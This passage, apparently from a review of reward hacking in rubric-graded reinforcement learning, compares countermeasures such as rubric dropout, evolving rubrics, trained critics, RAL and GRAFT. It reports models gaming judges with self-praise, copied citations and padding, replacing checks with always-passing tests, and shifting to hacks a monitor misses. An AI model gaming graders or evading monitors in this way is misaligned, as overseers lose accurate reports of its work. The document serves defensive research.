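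A second test program is more useful than a second judge. If someone writes new tests with different inputs, a function that memorised the old answers will fail them. A second judge often makes the same mistakes as the first. The trick in Liu and colleagues' study also worked on GPT-4.1, and Yue and Vance's five judges mostly rejected the same correct answers.

These advantages are greatest when a task is completely specified and the policy can't access the grader. Patching a finite test suite can't make it complete, and each new permission gives a coding agent another possible way to game its score. Hiding the tests blocks the most obvious way, but GPT-5.6 Sol used its own submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

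## Which countermeasures reduce reward hacking, and by how much?

No program can check whether a judge has applied a rubric correctly, so most tests of countermeasures rely on other judges. Only a few use people or hidden answer keys.

Training against a rubric can fail because the judge makes errors or because the rubric is incomplete. Developers may miss either problem if the judges they use to check the policy make the same mistakes as the judge used to train it.

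### Changing the rubric

Normally, all of a rubric's criteria count at every training step, and many recur across prompts. If a bulleted summary at the top satisfies "well-organized" regardless of what follows, a policy can use it to earn reward on almost every prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks earn reward less reliably. At each step they dropped a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computed the reward from the rest. They used the same remaining criteria for all 16 responses to a prompt so that GRPO could still compare the scores. The method needs no extra judging because the judge already rules on all the criteria in one pass.

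Suppose two responses each score 6 points above their group's average. The first leads on a single criterion worth 6 points, the second on six criteria worth 1 point each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is always 0 or 6, while the second stays between 2 and 4 more than three-quarters of the time. A trick aimed at one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind the method, not as a proven explanation of its results.

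During training, GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 policies' answers against medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policies' answers to questions that weren't in the training data. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
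|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. With 50% dropout, the science policy had fallen 16.4 points below its best score by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. GPT-4o-mini still made mistakes, because removing criteria doesn't make a judge more accurate. Late in the science run, it gave credit that Claude rejected on 29.5% of criteria, down from 37.3%.

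The gains in medicine may be noise. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of their settings, a 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. Without dropout, the average was 23.2. The 7-point gain in science is larger than the 3.1-point difference between the two runs.

Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. One rubric, about a childhood injury called nursemaid's elbow, has three criteria that reward stating that it becomes rare after about age 5. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a block. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across two subjects and three policy sizes. However, the 2.8-point gain came from the setting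 they ran twice, and in the other pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

Developers can also write criteria against tricks they have already seen. *AdvancedIF* (2025) adds such criteria to its rubrics for instruction following. Without them, the policy wrote overlong responses or added text that misled the judge into giving a high score. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much hacking the criteria prevented.

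The same work changed how verdicts combine into a reward. With a weighted average, a response can make up for a failed requirement by meeting several easy ones. Rewarding a response only if it met every criterion gave Llama 4 Maverick an average score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for partial credit. This all-or-nothing reward may suit short rubrics best, because with 30 criteria every response in a group might fail, and the group would then give GRPO no learning signal.

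A fixed list of criteria can't cover a trick that nobody has thought of. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites the Rubric Anchors project, in which policies learned to insert sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often convinced the judge. A criterion against such self-praise is easy to write once someone has noticed it.

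Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria during training. For each prompt, they pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences between the paired responses that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria. For example, a rubric might reward a chemistry answer for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full score as a more focused answer, until o3-mini compares the two and adds a criterion that covers the difference.

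They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics, with and without these additions. The additions raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the rise was only from 28.0% to 30.4%, and the untrained model scored 28.2%. Much of the gain may therefore come from longer answers. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four questions out of 198. Adding the fixed requirements that Viswanathan and colleagues had used lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 44.4% but raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 52.4% to 53.8%.

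In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the model's latest reports and writes criteria that reward new strengths or penalise new faults. If the model starts copying passages word for word to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise the copying. Without the evolving criteria, the model's average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew during training. This comparison measured report quality, so it doesn't show how much copying or other hacking the criteria prevented.

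To limit costs, Shao and colleagues keep the criteria on which responses differ most and delete any on which all responses score the same. This suits GRPO, which can't learn from equal scores. But it means the method can discourage a trick only while some responses avoid it. If every response to a prompt copies its sources, for example, a criterion against copying gives them all the same score, and the system deletes it.

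A related objection in *RubricArmor* (2026) is that rubrics updated in this way adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced. The paper proposes simulating the policy's hacking and repairing the rubric before training starts.

### Separating good answers from better ones

As a policy improves, most of its responses meet the rubric's broad criteria, so the rubric no longer distinguishes between them. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that this stalls learning and encourages superficial shortcuts, and it trains a rubric writer alongside the policy to supply finer criteria. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces overoptimisation to rewards that can't distinguish excellent responses from merely good ones, so it derives criteria by comparing strong responses.

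*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, rewards the rubric writer for criteria that separate responses. The writer is given the policy's current responses and produces yes-or-no criteria, which a frozen judge applies. If a share v of the responses meets a criterion, that criterion scores v(1 − v), and the writer's reward is the weighted average of these scores over the rubric. A criterion scores 0.25 if half the responses meet it, about 0.11 if one in eight does, and zero if all of them do.

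On its own, this reward could be earned with a meaningless distinction, such as whether a response begins with a vowel. The reward would also stay the same if the judge reversed every verdict. The writer therefore gets a further reward when its criteria correctly order a fixed set of seven responses with known ranks.

In AlpacaEval comparisons scored by a language-model judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way won 67.1%, against 58.5% for one trained on fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. WeChat also tested a larger model trained by this method on users of its search service, and reported significant increases in searches, time spent and positive user behaviour, without giving figures. Time spent is also a proxy, because a user might stay longer either because an answer is useful or because it takes longer to read.

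Yang and colleagues found some evidence against giving more weight to criteria that separate responses. They applied a simplified version of POW3R, a method that does this, to their fixed medical rubrics. The policy's score late in training averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified rubrics. They suspect that the criteria on which responses differ most are often the ones the policy is learning to game. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it is a reason to check that a new distinction between responses reflects their quality.

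### Changing the judge

A stronger judge is the simplest remedy for judge error. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b gave much less undeserved credit than GPT-4o-mini. But cost limits how often a stronger judge can be used. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic checks because it costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

A weaker judge doesn't always do much harm. Shao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 models to write and apply their rubrics, then tried replacing both with the 8-billion-parameter model they had started training from. After 1,000 steps, the policy averaged 58.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Their rubrics draw on retrieved documents, which give a weak judge information it would otherwise lack.

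Developers can also train a judge on its own mistakes. REFORM, a 2025 method for conventional reward models, uses the model's own scores to guide it in generating responses that the model scores wrongly, then adds them to the model's training data. Zhao and colleagues similarly retrained judges on near-empty answers, but they had to know beforehand that such answers fooled the judges. Both methods correct only the mistakes that have been found.

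### Giving the judge an opponent's view

Kenton and colleagues, whose policy had learned to impersonate its judge, tried adding a critic. The same model wrote solutions to mathematics problems as the solver and argued that they were wrong as the critic, and the judge read both sides. If the judge accepted a solution in six of eight samples, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

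Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, which closed nearly half of the gap between training without the critic and training on the real answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters most on tasks without an answer key, where developers can't measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, it won almost every case by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. The limit prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it received more reward for attacking them. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution.

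Two simpler countermeasures failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up reward hacking, and a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver did no better than no critic.

### A judge that learns from examples

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which needs no rubric, only examples of good answers. A judge learns to distinguish these examples from the policy's answers, and the policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being one of the examples. The judge and the policy both keep training, so a trick stops raising the reward once the judge learns to detect it.

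An experiment by Bou and colleagues shows why training the judge alongside the policy might help. They first trained a policy to write research abstracts using a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was shown a real abstract and a generated one and asked to pick the real one. They told Haiku, but not the policy, that the real abstracts were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, yet 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge was trained alongside the policy, almost all the generated abstracts were biomedical, and their topics varied.

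RAL was also tested on three tasks whose answer keys the judge never used. In the table, the combined reward is the judge's score multiplied by the program's score of 0 or 1.

| Training method | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Arithmetic puzzles in code | Formulas of molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Program check and judge combined | 92.5% | 85.4% | 77.6% |
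| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| Imitating the examples | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched or beat the program check. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer, which gave it some advantage in the comparison. On molecular formulas, plain imitation of the examples beat every kind of reinforcement learning.

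The hardest test was writing abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants from their titles alone. For this test, the judge also trained on a sample of the policy's past outputs, so that it could still detect exploits the policy had used earlier. Biomedical experts then saw pairs of abstracts, one real and one generated, and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The error rate was 44% for the model before training and 21% to 37% for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

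This is strong evidence that the abstracts looked real. But the policy saw only titles, so any preliminary findings it described were invented. RAL rewards resemblance to good answers, so when the policy lacks the facts, a convincing invention can earn the same reward as a good answer.

### Changing the training

Multiplying the judge's score by the program's, as Bou and colleagues do, is a useful way to combine them because an answer that fails the program's check gets no reward, whatever the judge's score. In the Qwen team's 9:1 mixture, by contrast, a high score from the judge can outweigh a failed check. But multiplication protects only the qualities a program can test. A program might confirm that a medical answer gives the right dose, but not that its explanation is clear.

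Early stopping needs no change to the reward. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs, it would have captured nearly all the benefit of dropout, since the best scores with and without dropout were almost equal. It is hard to tell when scores have peaked, though the self-internalization gap described by Mahmoud and colleagues can help.

Penalising detected hacks is a common response, but it can teach a model to use hacks that go undetected. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In one of the paper's simple environments, a model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and earns a small bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor, a program that looks for hacks, catches the first three words but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised what the monitor caught, the model learned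 to say "indeed" consistently.

Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and controls where the model stores what it learns. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete after training. Each response updates both sets unless the monitor flags it, in which case it updates only the set to be deleted.

GRAFT was tested on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns a solution and the test that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by removing the rule that it may use each number only once. The monitor caught only the replaced tests.

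| Training method | What the model did |
|---|---|
| No countermeasure | Replaced the test in most responses |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | Stopped replacing the test, but removed the rule in about 26% of responses |
| Two sets of neurons, without using the monitor | Still cheated in about 22% of responses after deletion |
| GRAFT | Cheated in almost none after deletion |

A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the penalty had worked perfectly. With GRAFT, the model still replaced the test in up to 38% of responses during training, but those hacks earned full reward, so training put little pressure on it to find hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. After deletion, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version where cheating was impossible.

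GRAFT needs honest solutions to reinforce, and training contains none if the model comes to cheat on every attempt. Deleting neurons can also remove useful skills, and in several environments the model did worse at the intended task than one trained with a penalty. Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties fail and didn't measure how common such settings are. All their reinforcement-learning monitors were simple programs, so it is unknown whether GRAFT works when the monitor is a language model looking for padded or misleading answers.

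### Which failure each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Reported effect | What checked the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Judge error | Late scores about 2 points higher in medicine and 7 in science | A stronger judge |
| Criteria against known tricks | Judge error, incomplete rubric | Fewer overlong or misleading responses; no figure | Inspection of responses |
| Criteria from paired responses | Incomplete rubric | AlpacaEval win rate up 8.6 points, or 2.4 after correcting for length | Judges |
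| DR Tulu's evolving rubrics | Incomplete rubric | Up to 2 points | Judges |
| DynamicRubric | Incomplete rubric | AlpacaEval win rate up 8.6 points over fixed rubrics | Judges; live users, without figures |
| Larger judge | Judge error | Undeserved new credit in medicine down from 39–65% to 15–21% | A panel of judges |
| Trained critic | Judge error | Peak accuracy up 2.1 points, with no later collapse | Answer key |
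| RAL | Judge error, incomplete rubric | Experts misled in 55% of comparisons, up from 44% | Biomedical experts |
| GRAFT | Shared blind spot of reward and monitor | Cheating near zero, against 26% with a penalty | Hidden tests |

These effects come from different models and tasks, so they can't be ranked or added together. The remedies for incomplete rubrics have the weakest support, because nearly all the evidence comes from judges that may share a bias toward longer answers. Only RAL and DynamicRubric were evaluated by people, and neither evaluation asked experts whether the answers were correct or useful. The evidence for GRAFT and the trained critic is firmer because it comes from a hidden test or an answer key, which doesn't have a judge's biases. However, that evidence comes from arithmetic and mathematics.

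### A procedure for one training run

Suppose a team wants to train a model to answer patients' questions, using rubrics and an inexpensive judge.

1. **Audit the judge.** Before training, clinicians rule on each criterion for several hundred of the policy's own responses, and the team compares their rulings with the judge's. Rezaei and colleagues collected such rulings for 500 prompts in each of two domains, and found that judges matched people less well on expert questions than on general ones. The team counts undeserved credit separately from missed credit, because a policy can exploit only the former. It also adds empty answers, self-praise and other known tricks, and estimates how often the policy produces each one.

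2. **Hold out an evaluation without a rubric.** The team sets aside 300 questions. A stronger judge from another developer compares the current policy's answers with the starting model's, in both orders and without seeing the rubric. Clinicians do the same for a smaller sample at longer intervals, since two judges may share a blind spot. With 300 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

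3. **Track the gap.** Every 20 steps, the team also has the stronger judge apply the rubric to the held-out answers and compares its scores with the training judge's. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the gap widened from 29 to 44 points while the stronger judge's score fell, which a constant difference in strictness can't explain. The team also compares early and late responses for growing length, repeated phrases and other habits.

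4. **Decide when to stop.** The team sets the rule in advance, for example to stop after three successive checks below the best win rate. If the policy wins 62% of comparisons at step 240, then 59%, 57% and 54%, the team stops at step 300 and returns to the version from step 240. Clinicians compare that version with the starting model before anyone releases it. If they prefer the starting model, the team reads the answers they rejected. Where the judge credited something that isn't there, it needs a better judge. Where an answer meets every criterion and is still bad, it needs a better rubric.
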